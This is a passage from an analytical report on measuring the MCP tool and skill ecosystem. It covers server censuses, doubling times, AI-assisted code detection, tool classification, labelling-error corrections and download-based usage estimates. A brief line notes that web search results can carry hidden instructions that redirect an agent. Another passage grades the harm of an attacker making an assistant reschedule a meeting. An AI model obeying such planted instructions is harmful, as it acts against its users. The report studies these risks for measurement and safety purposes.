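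Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those in a registry that install through npm, and tried to connect to each without making repairs. Of these, 48.8% responded properly, 37.5% never started and 13.3% lacked credentials. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so roughly half of these packages work as published. In a hand-picked set, 66.7% passed the same test, so a curated sample can overstate the share of servers that work. Servers that run on remote machines did no better. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 76 of 179 listed addresses accepted a connection. A server that fails to connect may still be in use, since its developer may have moved it, but a count of published servers clearly overstates how many an agent could call today.

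Three other censuses each use their own inclusion rules. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) covers five registries and includes only servers that depend on one of the standard MCP software kits. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) includes only repositories that its creators verified, and covers client programs and gateways as well as servers. Tounoussi and colleagues keep every candidate from directories, package registries and code searches, and warn that their counts describe the dataset, not the whole population.

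| Census | Data from | Where the researchers looked | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | March 2025 | MCP.so, the largest of 15 collections | Servers the site reported | 4,774 |
| Lin and colleagues | June 2025 | MCP.so | Servers, after removing dead links and duplicates | 13,875 |
| *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* | June–July 2025 | Five registries | Servers that depend on an MCP software kit | 67,057 |
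| Guo and colleagues | 2025 | Several marketplaces | Valid entries | 8,656 |
| Wu and colleagues | December 2025 | Eight public sources | Distinct servers, after comparing code | 56,053 |
| Stein | October 2025 and February 2026 | GitHub and Smithery | Starred servers with documented tools | 19,388 |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Directories, package registries and code search | Candidate projects | 78,302 |
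| *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* | Published July 2026 | GitHub | Verified servers, clients and gateways | 2,297 |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | August 2026 | The official registry | All servers listed | 21,643 |
| Tang and colleagues | Published October 2026 | 17 marketplaces | Repositories with accessible code | 124,267 |

The last column doesn't reliably show growth, because the counts also depend on the program that collects them. The count in *A First Look* is almost five times as large as Lin and colleagues', though the two are only about a month apart. Counts vary even for a single site. Lin and colleagues extracted about 13,900 servers from MCP.so in June 2025, Wu and colleagues 6,772 that December, and Tang and colleagues 17,858 in 2026. The site itself is unlikely to have halved and then nearly tripled in size.

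The best choice of sources also changes quickly. Stein left out the official registry because in February 2026 it was about a tenth the size of Smithery. Six months later it listed 21,643 servers, more than Stein's entire dataset. A long-running monitor will have to add sources. When it does, it should publish the old and new counts side by side for a few months so readers can distinguish growth from wider coverage.

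### Skills and finished agents

A skill is a reusable set of written instructions that tells an agent how to carry out a particular workflow, such as preparing a monthly sales report. Stein suggests monitoring skills as well as tools because agents increasingly work through browsers and whole computers. Researchers can tell what work is involved from a skill for filing tax returns, but not from a tool that clicks a mouse.

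Skill marketplaces have the same problems as server marketplaces, in a more extreme form. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) searched four marketplaces with 110 keywords related to software engineering and collected 775,790 results. Removing duplicates within and across marketplaces left 25,139 skills, or 3%. The study judged 13,564 of these relevant, but the repositories of 2,067 of those (15%) no longer existed. *Agent Skills* (2026) covered a different marketplace, where 46.3% of listings shared a name with at least one other. Skills with the same name may have different contents, so that figure is an upper limit on exact copying under the same name, and it does not include copies under new names.

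A few publishers can also produce a large share of the total. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) uses a copy of the marketplace skills.sh with 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers, an average of about 15 each. Of the 123,319 skills in English, fewer than half had at least ten downloads a week. Researchers cannot apply the same popularity threshold to every marketplace, either. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of two marketplaces, reports that one displays stars and the other downloads.

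Nothing comparable exists for finished agents. The index by Staufer and colleagues covers 30 hand-picked products. Some companies, such as ByteDance with Coze and Tencent with Yuanqi, run stores for add-ons to their own assistants, but Hou and colleagues point out that these add-ons work only on the platform that hosts them. A census of MCP servers omits these add-ons.

### Measuring growth

The doubling time is a convenient way to compare growth over periods of different lengths. If a quantity grows from N0 to N1 in a time t, and grows at a constant percentage rate, it doubles every

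T = t × ln 2 / ln(N1 / N0),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Stein counts 4,888 tools in January 2025 and 177,436 in February 2026, 13 months later. The ratio is 36.3, whose logarithm is 3.59, and ln 2 is 0.693. The doubling time is therefore 13 × 0.693 / 3.59, or about 2.5 months. As a check, 13 months contain 5.2 such periods, and doubling 5.2 times multiplies a number by about 36.

The doubling time is not very sensitive to errors in the starting figure, which the backdating and deletions described above could cause. If the true figure for January 2025 were half of Stein's, the doubling time would be 2.1 months, and if it were twice as large, 3.1 months. The assumption of a constant growth rate is a bigger weakness. MCP was two months old in January 2025, and growth from near zero is almost always fast in percentage terms, so the formula summarises growth over those 13 months but is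 not a forecast.

The doubling-time formula also gives misleading results when the counting method changes between the two dates. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites one crawl that found 15,082 skills on a marketplace in December 2025 and another that found 73,193 a month later, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Some of that growth may be real, but two crawls by different people can differ just because one was more thorough.

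Stein's total is cumulative. Each month's figure includes every tool from earlier months, so the total can't fall, even if developers abandon their servers. Suppose 1,000 servers exist and all of them work. Over the next month, developers publish 100 more and 150 old ones stop working. The cumulative count rises to 1,100, although an agent can now use only 950.

Wu and colleagues' collection had 129,059 listings in December 2025. *Rethinking MCP Security*, by Tang and colleagues, gives a count of 113,927 for the updated version from Chen, An and colleagues (2026). The drop doesn't necessarily mean that fewer servers exist, since the compilers may have changed their sources or how they handle duplicates. The most informative figures would be the number of new servers each month, the cumulative total, and the share of a random sample that still works.

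### Detecting tools written with AI

Developers increasingly use coding agents to write the servers that other agents will call. Stein looks for traces of this in each project's history on GitHub, which consists of commits, or saved changes, each with a short message. Four kinds of trace count:

- a line at the end of a commit message, called a trailer, that names an AI tool as co-author, which some coding agents add automatically;
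- a configuration file for a coding agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`;
- a commit or a proposed change from the account of a known AI bot;
- a mention of an AI coding tool in a commit message or a proposed change, which is the least reliable of the four because some tool names are also ordinary words.

One trace of AI use is enough for a server to count, so a server on which an agent corrected a single line counts the same as one it wrote from scratch. "AI-assisted" is more accurate than "AI-written" for this reason. Stein's headline figures include only traces from the first 30 days after a project's creation, to avoid counting projects that adopted AI later.

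By this measure, 28% of the servers and 36% of the tools had AI assistance. The AI-assisted servers had about 12 tools each and the others about eight. The AI-assisted share of new servers rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude accounted for 69% of all AI-assisted servers. Stein's blog post for the AI Security Institute gives slightly different figures: 29% of servers, 38% of tools, and 55% of new servers in January 2026. The paper's figures are better to cite because its data run a month later and it describes the method in full.

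It is hard to say how much of the rise is real. Using Claude Code usually leaves a trace, but copying code from a chatbot does not. If developers merely switched from copying code to using Claude Code, the measured share would rise even though AI wrote the same amount of code. Still, a rise from 6% to 62% is large, and the method misses some AI use at both the start and the end of the period.

Stein also compared the method with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 197 projects, applying Pangram to the READMEs and the method to the project histories.

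| | Pangram: README mostly AI-written | Pangram: README not mostly AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of a coding agent | 24 | 31 |
| No traces | 61 | 81 |

The two methods agreed on 105 of the 197 projects (53.3%), barely more than the roughly 53.0% expected by chance given how often each one flagged a project. Traces of a coding agent appeared in 28% of projects whether or not Pangram flagged the README (24 of 85 flagged and 31 of 112 unflagged).

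Stein's explanation is that the methods measure different things, because many people use a chatbot to write only the documentation or only the code. That is plausible, but it means the comparison cannot confirm the 28% figure or show how much too low it is. A better test would be to ask a few hundred developers how they wrote their servers and compare their answers with the traces.

Coding agents could eventually make the census less useful. They should increase the number of published tools at first, but an agent that can write a reliable tool in seconds may have no reason to look for a published one. It could write a tool for a single task and delete it afterwards, and no public catalogue would record it.

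## Classifying tools by function, environment and stakes

In a count of published tools, one that reads a bank balance weighs as much as one that empties the account. To learn what agents could do with the tools in a census, a researcher has to label each one. Four of the attributes in Stein's dataset serve this purpose:

- Function. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model.
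- Generality. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's payment system. A general-purpose tool opens an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer.
- Task domain, the kind of work the tool supports.
- Stakes, which Stein approximates with a rating of the occupation that does this work.

### Where the categories come from

The division by function comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US standards agency. In *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, CAISI set out two ways to sort tools, one of which is by what they enable a model to do.

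| Purpose | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internet search, internal databases, diagnostics |
| Reasoning | Planning, analysis, resource management | Path-finding models, calculators, memory |
| Action | Authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, human interaction, agent interaction | Logins, website interactions, file operations, calendars, robotic arms, phone calls, sub-agents |

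Some boundaries between the categories are arbitrary. A tool that saves notes to the agent's memory counts as reasoning even though it writes data, while a code interpreter counts as action even if the code only adds two numbers. Perception tools also carry risks. A web search can return text with hidden instructions for the agent, and a tool that reads private files becomes dangerous when the agent also has one that sends messages.

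CAISI's other scheme combines a tool's permissions (read-only, constrained write or full write) with whether the environment is trusted. A coding agent in a trusted repository has full write access in a trusted environment, while an agent that controls a whole computer has full write access in an untrusted one. Stein's generality label is simpler but doesn't record whether the environment is trusted. A tool that can open any file on the user's own computer and a tool that browses the web both count as general-purpose, although strangers write most of what is on the web.

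### Three servers classified in full

Stein's instructions to the labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, include several worked examples. The generality labels below are Stein's, and the labels in the other rows come from applying the definitions to each server's tools.

| | asher-mcp | base-mcp | DesktopCommanderMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitors connected bank accounts | Operates a wallet on the Base blockchain | Controls a computer |
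| Perception tools | `get_accounts`, `get_account_balance`, `get_transactions`, `get_investment_holdings` | `get_balance`, `get_transaction` | `read_file` |
| Reasoning tools | None | `estimate_gas` | None |
| Action tools | None | `send_transaction`, `deploy_contract`, `interact_contract` | `execute_command`, `write_file`, `kill_process` |
| Generality | Narrow | Narrow | General |
| Likely domain | Business and finance | Business and finance | IT |
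| Likely stakes | Not scored, as it has no action tools | High | Medium |

Even these servers include tools that are hard to classify. `estimate_gas` calculates a transaction fee, which makes it a reasoning tool, but it could count as a perception tool if it looks up the current price on the network. `deploy_contract` publishes a program on the blockchain and could be classified under IT.

A server's function is the highest function of any of its tools, so base-mcp is an action server even though three of its six tools change nothing. For generality, Stein instead labels the server and gives that label to all its tools, so `read_file` is a general-purpose perception tool.

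The tool names show fairly well what an agent can do with the wallet, but very little of what it can do with the desktop controller, because `execute_command` can run almost any program on the machine. The controller's description mentions mouse and keyboard control, but none of the four listed tools provides it.

Another of Stein's examples labels a server general-purpose even though its README contains almost no detail. "Unclear" would be a better label. Stein's filter for undocumented tools limits the problem, but the example could still teach the model to treat poor documentation as a sign of broad access.

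### Matching each tool to a task

To find a tool's domain, Stein matches it to one of 18,796 O*NET task statements. They don't fit into a model's context window together, so the model searches a hierarchy that Stein built beforehand:

1. A program converts each task statement, together with its occupation's title, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups similar tasks into 400 clusters of between 12 and 142 tasks.
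2. The program assigns each cluster to whichever of 12 broad categories is closest in meaning.
3. For each tool, the model chooses one of the 12 categories, then one of about 33 clusters in that category, then one of about 47 tasks in that cluster.

The model therefore considers about 92 options per tool. But it can't recover from an early mistake, because once it chooses the wrong category, the right task is no longer among its options. If it made each of the three choices correctly 80% of the time, it would reach the right task only 51% of the time.

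O*NET tasks are also much more specific than most tools. The consultant's `send_email` could support nearly every office job in the database, so assigning it to any single task is somewhat arbitrary. At the lower levels of the hierarchy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on less than 70% of assignments. Stein therefore reports domains only at the level of the 12 categories.

### What developers have published

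| Domain | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IT systems | 119,685 | 67% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 31,882 | 18% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 8,989 | 5% |
| Art, culture and religion | 6,053 | 3% |
| Education, HR and professional development | 1,857 | 1% |
| The seven other categories, including healthcare and logistics | 8,968 | 5% |

Stein's blog post puts finance and business at 14% of tools, but in the paper 14% is the share of servers.

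Computer and mathematical occupations employ under 2% of the world's workers, so developers are mostly building tools for people like themselves. The 67% may be somewhat too high, though, because every MCP tool is software with a technical description, and a model could easily classify a document converter under IT even if only lawyers use it. As a check, Stein also used a program to group servers by the similarity of their descriptions, without using O*NET. It found recognisable groups such as trading and e-commerce but left a quarter of the servers ungrouped. The domains therefore reflect real groupings, but the check can't determine where borderline tools belong.

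By function, 50.6% of published tools are for perception, 36.0% for action and 13.4% for reasoning. However, action tools account for most downloads.

General-purpose servers make up about 21% of servers but supply only 14% of tools. They average roughly six tools each, compared with ten for narrow-purpose servers. A developer who provides full control of a browser doesn't need a separate tool for every website. A count of tools therefore understates how much general-purpose servers expand what agents can do.

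### Agreement between the model and people

Stein compared the model's labels with those of 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Eight labelled a random set of 100 tools and six a random set of 100 servers, without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of labels for function and 72% for generality. For domain, they agreed on 78% of labels for whole servers and 74% for single tools, which the table of domains counts.

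Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the people agreed with one another. The model's labels play no part in it. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, averaged over all pairs of people. If six of eight people call a tool an action tool and two call it a perception tool, 16 of the 28 pairs agree, or 57%. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each category's overall share of the labels and adding the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

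The correction for chance matters most when one category dominates. Suppose two people sort tools into two classes, and each puts 90% of the tools in the same class. Even if they labeled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82% of tools (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

If two people classify 200 tools, and each puts 20 in the rare class "can move money", they could disagree on 30 tools. Each would then have chosen 15 that the other did not, and only five would have been chosen by both. They would agree on 85% of all tools, but on only five of the 35 that at least one of them thought could move money, which are the tools a financial regulator cares about.

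Some statisticians think kappa is too low in such cases. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04, because nearly all the trials randomised individuals. Zec and colleagues recommend another statistic, AC1, which never puts chance agreement above 50%. It gave 0.88 for the same data. AC1 is reasonable for describing how often labels coincide, but these data barely show whether the evaluators could recognise a community trial, since one evaluator found none and the others found four and six.

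A simple test of Stein's labels is to ask how often someone would match the model by always giving its most common answer.

| Label | Human–model agreement | Fleiss' kappa among the people | Match from always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function, tools | 81% | 0.7 | 51% |
| Domain, tools | 74% | 0.57 | 67% |
| Domain, servers | 78% | 0.32 | 68% |
| Generality, servers | 72% | 0.3 | 79% |

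The function labels do much better than a constant answer, and the domain labels do only moderately better. For generality, labeling every server narrow-purpose would have matched the model more often than the validators did. The shares of general-purpose tools are therefore rough at best. The low kappa suggests that people don't share an understanding of "general-purpose". A clearer definition might fix that, but a newer model could at most label more consistently.

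### Correcting a share for labelling errors

Labelling errors don't simply cancel out. Sensitivity is the proportion of real action tools that the model labels as action tools, and specificity is the proportion of other tools that it correctly labels as something else. If the true share of action tools is p, the measured share q is:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

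p = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Stein's download-weighted share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, but if both equal the 81% agreement on function, the true share would have risen from (0.27 − 0.19) / 0.62, or about 13%, to (0.65 − 0.19) / 0.62, or about 74%. When the two error rates are equal, misclassification moves every measured share towards 50%, so the real rise would be 61 percentage points instead of 38. The same correction would reduce the share of action tools among published tools from 36% to 27%.

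The model's error rates may be unequal. Each pair of values below would make the model right about 81% of the time on published tools.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | November 2024 | February 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 13% | 74% | 61 |
| 0.67 | 0.95 | 35% | 97% | 61 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 7% | 59% | 52 |

The share of action tools rises steeply in every row, but its level is very uncertain. The actual errors are probably smaller than those in this table, because the 81% agreement rate also counts confusions between perception and reasoning as disagreements, and these don't affect that share. Stein could clarify the size of the errors by publishing a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gave each label to tools that people had put in each category.

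A hundred tools would still be a small sample for estimating a labeller's sensitivity. If 36 of them are action tools, an estimated sensitivity of 81% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that when the measured share is 30% and the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, it takes about 200 human-labelled examples to get a confidence interval less than ten points wide.

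### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it magnifies any error in the measured share when the labeller is weak. If the divisor is 0.62, an error of one point becomes 1.6 points, and if it is 0.1, the error becomes ten points. A divisor of zero means the labels contain no information.

The formula can also produce impossible results. The model labelled 13.4% of published tools as reasoning tools, and with a specificity of 0.81 this would imply a true share of minus 9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but the negative share suggests that the assumed specificity is wrong for reasoning tools.

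*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a checking model that found no problems in a batch, which left the correction formula with nothing to correct. A census that finds no tools for prescribing drugs would have the same problem if its labeller tended to miss them. The paper also warns against mixing error rates and shares from different levels, so error rates measured on whole servers shouldn't be used to correct a share of tools.

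Error rates may also differ over time or between groups, which can distort comparisons. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' accuracy on test questions, as graded by a third model. In one case, using the same error rates for both models made the better one appear worse. Tool descriptions from 2026 may likewise be harder or easier to label than those from 2024. A modest change in error rates could not explain Stein's rise of 38 points, but it might explain a rise of three or four.

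Weighting tools by downloads also complicates the correction for labelling errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) measures how often Pinterest users see harmful posts, weighting each post by its views. If the model makes more mistakes on popular posts, error rates from an unweighted sample will give the wrong correction. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their validation sample with the same weights as the main one. Stein's validators labelled a random sample of tools, although 13 servers account for 79% of downloads from npm. Labelling the tools on those servers by hand would be simpler than correcting the model's labels afterwards.

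The correction treats human labels as correct. That is defensible for function, but the kappa for generality is 0.3, so the estimated error rates for generality would depend heavily on who did the labeling.

### What the stakes score measures

Stein rates a tool's stakes using an O*NET survey in which workers report how much their decisions usually affect other people and their employer's reputation, image or finances. Each occupation has a score from 0 to 100, and Stein calls scores below 50 low, 50 to 75 medium and above 75 high. Stein finds that most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration.

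The average occupation is medium-stakes, so many tools would land in the middle band even if developers chose occupations at random. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, a third-party display of O*NET data, gives a mean of 3.78 on a scale of 1 to 5 across 894 occupations, or about 70 out of 100.

An occupation's score also barely predicts how many action tools exist for it. The curve Stein fitted to the two, leaving out occupations with no tools, explains about 3% of the variation. Accountants, financial managers and financial services agents have more action tools than the curve predicts. But the curve fits so poorly that many occupations must lie far from it, so the raw tool counts are better evidence of activity in finance than the distance from the curve.

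The bigger problem is that the score is assigned to an occupation, and every occupation includes both trivial and serious tasks. Stein notes that medical tools can process images but not authorise prescriptions, yet both actions would get a clinician's score. A tool that attaches a receipt to an expense claim could get an accountant's high score, while `execute_command`, which can erase a disk, would probably get a systems administrator's medium score. Stein also gives grading students in bulk as an example of a low-stakes action, though the stakes may be higher for the students.

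The stakes scores also depend on the part of the O*NET search that Stein trusts least, which is matching a tool to a single occupation. Stein identifies the occupation from the one task the model chose, and the tool takes that occupation's stakes score. Grouping tools only into broad occupational families may be about as reliable as using the 12 categories.

### Reversibility and the size of the effect

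An alternative is to rate the action itself. CAISI's workshop raised reversibility as one possible basis for a taxonomy, and Stein suggests it for future work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) has since classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers by reversibility.

| Class | What can be undone | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The tool changes nothing | 62.1% |
| R1 | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | 5.8% |
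| R2 | A further action can make up for the change at a known cost | 3.4% |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% |
| R4 | Nothing can undo the change | 21.5% |

More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore labelled irreversible. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and are much less certain than the decimals make them look. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, he agreed with only 50.7%. He chose a higher class for 67 tools and a lower one for six, so the draft labels may understate how many tools take actions that are hard to undo.

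MCP provides similar information that takes less work to collect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes optional hints that developers can attach to a tool, including whether it only reads data, whether it is destructive and whether it reaches external services. A researcher could collect these hints automatically, but developers can get them wrong or lie. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, which differed from the draft labels for about a quarter of the tools.

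Reversibility is hard to classify partly because it depends on the circumstances. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit, but also erased changes that someone else had made since. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, yet *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) classes it as destructive because the recipients have read it.

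A useful rating of a tool's stakes must include the size of an action's possible effects, such as how much money or how many records or people it can reach, as well as whether the action can be reversed. An agent can't unsend a thank-you note, but the note does no harm. A bank might refund a large mistaken payment after a week, but the firm might be unable to pay its staff in the meantime.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm from attacks on agents by whether an action is reversible and whether it reaches outsiders or uses special privileges. Deleting a file is level 3. Rescheduling a calendar event is reversible, but it can be level 2 or level 4 depending on the participants. If an attacker made the consultant's assistant move her client meeting, the harm could therefore be graded as more severe than deleting a file.

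A public catalogue can't name the participants, because their names appear only when an agent calls the tool. A census could instead record the worst outcome a tool permits and any built-in limit, such as a maximum payment or number of recipients. Only the limit distinguishes a wallet that can send at most £10 from one that can send its entire balance, because both are irreversible action tools for the same occupation.

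## Estimating use from downloads and installs

Anyone can publish a tool, and many published tools probably have no users. Researchers mostly estimate use from download counts, because these are public for npm and PyPI packages. Stein's most striking result, the shift towards tools that act, comes from weighting each tool by its server's downloads.

### What a download records

npm's *numeric precision matters*, the registry's own explanation of its figures, defines a download as one successful delivery of a package file. Nobody has to run the file afterwards. PyPI does not display download counts on its site, but it writes every download to a public log. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the log includes the time, the package, its version and the program that fetched it.

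Suppose the consultant's calendar server is an npm package. Over a month, the people around her might produce these records:

| Event | Downloads recorded |
|---|---|
| She installs the server on her laptop | 1 |
| Her assistant calls its tools 400 times | 0 |
| She restarts the server from the copy on her laptop | 0 |
| The developer releases four updates, and her laptop fetches each one | 4 |
| Her firm copies the package to an internal mirror, and 200 colleagues install it from there | 1 |
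| A software team tests the server on 50 new virtual machines | 50 |
| A colleague switches on the calendar connector built into the assistant | 0 |
| Another colleague connects to a calendar server that runs on its developer's machines | 0 |

The registry records 56 downloads, 50 of them from one team's tests, while 203 people have a calendar tool. Frequent releases also raise a server's download count without adding users, because a stored copy avoids another download only until the next version appears.

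### Mirrors, robots and automated builds

When a developer publishes an npm package, dozens of mirrors immediately copy it, and bots download it for analysis. If 40 of these machines download all 18 versions of a server, it has 720 downloads before anyone uses it. According to PyPI Stats, a website that charts Python downloads, mirrors inflate the counts of obscure packages, which may have few other downloads, but hide many installs of popular packages, because installs from a mirror aren't reported back.

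Tenable's *Download pumping* describes how attackers inflate download counts to make a malicious package look popular. They first publish many harmless versions, which mirrors and security scanners download automatically, and then release the malicious one. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a server is trustworthy.

Automated builds also inflate download counts. Many software teams have machines that rebuild and test their programs after each change. A machine that keeps its files will usually reuse a stored package, but a temporary one downloads everything again. Sonatype's older post *What Can We Learn From 200 Billion JavaScript Downloads* quotes npm's Laurie Voss as saying that npm's roughly 12 million users had installed an average of 1,000 packages each in a week, but that most people had installed very few, while some build machines had installed tens or hundreds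 of thousands.

The settings of build machines can change the download count. In *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a discussion among Python developers, one contributor points out that a popular installer now stores packages by default on build machines hosted by GitHub. As more teams adopt the installer, downloads could fall while use stays the same.

Researchers can remove some automated traffic from the PyPI figures, because the log names the program that made each download. In the Python Packaging User Guide's example, pytest, a program for testing software, had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, and pip, the standard installer, made 24.3 million of them (93%). But counting only pip downloads would also exclude people who use other installers, such as uv. PyPI Stats instead excludes downloads by four known mirror programs, but has no easy way to separate out automated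 builds. Another counting site, Pepy, gives higher figures than PyPI Stats, as lesteve notes in *PyPI in the face*, so anyone tracking downloads over time should use the same site throughout.

npm itself recommends treating its counts as "directional indicators" of popularity and warns that they do not show the number of users.

### Which servers have download data

Stein matched 3,854 of 19,388 servers (20%) to a package on npm or PyPI. The matched servers have 42,498 tools, about 11 each, while the unmatched servers have just under nine each. Some unmatched servers run on remote machines or directly from source code. Some may be in other registries, since Tounoussi and colleagues also found servers among packages for Rust, Java and .NET, and among Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

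Packages also cover a shrinking share of the servers in the official MCP registry. Afsar examined the whole registry twice in the summer of 2026:

| How users reach the server | 14 July 2026 | 22 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local package only | 8,340 (50.4%) | 10,530 (43.6%) |
| Remote connection only | 7,057 (42.6%) | 12,004 (49.7%) |
| Both | 852 (5.1%) | 1,224 (5.1%) |
| Neither stated | 299 (1.8%) | 377 (1.6%) |

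By August, download counts provided no information about the use of half the registry's servers. Afsar acknowledges that two dates 39 days apart don't establish a trend.

Download counts also miss the use of built-in connectors, which is probably a large gap. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's connector directory lists over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day. Someone who switches on one of these connectors downloads no package. Stein therefore warns that the download data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones organisations use routinely.

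### What the download data show

Stein collected monthly downloads from November 2024 to February 2026.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of use | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools' share of use, official company servers only | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% | 50% |

Monthly downloads grew 175-fold in 13 months, doubling about every 1.7 months. The number of published tools doubled about every 2.5 months over the same period, so monthly downloads per tool rose from about 16 to 79. More frequent updates or more automated builds could account for some of the growth in downloads, but they would have to increase enormously to explain a 175-fold rise by themselves.

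Growth in downloads of action tools came at first mostly from tools for particular programs and online services, and later from general-purpose tools, which control a browser or a whole computer. Stein's two trends overlap because 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools.

Servers mainly for software development and other IT work received 90% of downloads, although only 67% of published tools are for such work. Business, finance and customer service account for 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads. Either developers have published many business tools that few people want, or office workers reach such tools through connectors and remote servers. The download data can't distinguish between these explanations.

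The starting shares are less certain than the final ones. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, so the first month covers at most six days of use. Stein's blog post also gives the starting share of action tools as 24%, not 27%.

### Testing the shift to action tools

A registry records the installation of a server, but not which of its tools an agent calls. Stein therefore counts one install as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose people install a server with 20 action tools 1,000 times and a server with two perception tools 5,000 times:

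- The first server receives 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 action uses.
- The second receives 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 perception uses.
- Action tools therefore make up 67% of use (20,000 of 30,000), although only 17% of installs were of the action server (1,000 of 6,000).

If a developer splits one tool into five narrower ones, the server's weight rises fivefold even though agents can do nothing new. An alternative is to give each install a weight of one and divide it among the server's tools, which would produce 17% in the example. Neither weighting measures calls, because an agent may use one tool constantly and ignore the others, but a trend that appears with both does not depend on how developers divide their tools. IT's share of downloads is similar under both of Stein's methods, at 90% when he counts servers and 94% when every tool receives credit, but the action share still needs the same comparison.

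A second problem is that downloads are concentrated in a small share of servers. On npm, the top 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, and the top 10% account for 93.1%. The corresponding shares on PyPI are lower, at 42.9% and 74.5%.

The top 13 npm servers average 6.1% of npm downloads each. If the labelling model misclassified all the tools on three servers of that size, the action share of npm downloads could be wrong by 18 points, before any effect from the number of tools. A standard measure of concentration is one divided by the sum of the servers' squared shares, which gives the number of equally popular servers that would be just as concentrated. For npm, this number can't exceed about 21, even if the top 13 are all the same size. The estimate therefore has a much smaller effective sample than the thousands of servers it covers.

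The confidence bands around Stein's trend lines do not capture this problem, because they show how closely a curve fits the monthly figures. Even by this measure, the curve for general-purpose tools is uncertain. It levels off at 55% of downloads, but the confidence interval for that limit is 50% to 100%.

One successful product could also cause a real rise in the action share. Suppose action tools have 27 of 100 downloads, and a new browser-control server then attracts another 109 while nothing else changes. The action share rises to 65% (136 of 209). This rise would be important for understanding that server but would be weak evidence about agents that use other tools. Researchers can check for this effect by recalculating the trend with each of the 13 largest servers left out in turn. Stein's separate results for official servers are only a partial check, because these servers account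 for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the full data.

The shift could also partly reflect where people run their tools. A program that controls a laptop's browser usually has to run on that laptop, so people install it as a package, but a calendar or database tool can run remotely. If people switch from calendar packages to built-in connectors, those downloads disappear and browser tools make up a larger share of the remaining downloads, even if nobody changes what they do with agents.

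If 31% of the use of narrow-purpose tools had moved to connectors and remote servers, that could explain the whole rise in the share of general-purpose tools from 41% to 50%. This explanation is less convincing for action tools, because 80% of the use of all other tools would have had to move to raise the action share from 27% to 65%.

Virtual machines may also bias download counts in the same direction. Stein's example of a typical npm download is a developer adding the Playwright browser server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. A developer who starts a new machine for each of 30 tasks may download the server 30 times, while a colleague who uses a calendar server all month on one laptop downloads it once. If developers are more likely to use temporary machines for agents that control browsers or run code, download counts will exaggerate the use of those tools.

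The increase in the action share is large and remains after allowing for plausible labelling errors, so some of it is probably real. The increase in general-purpose tools is much weaker evidence that behaviour has changed.

### Counts from companies that run servers

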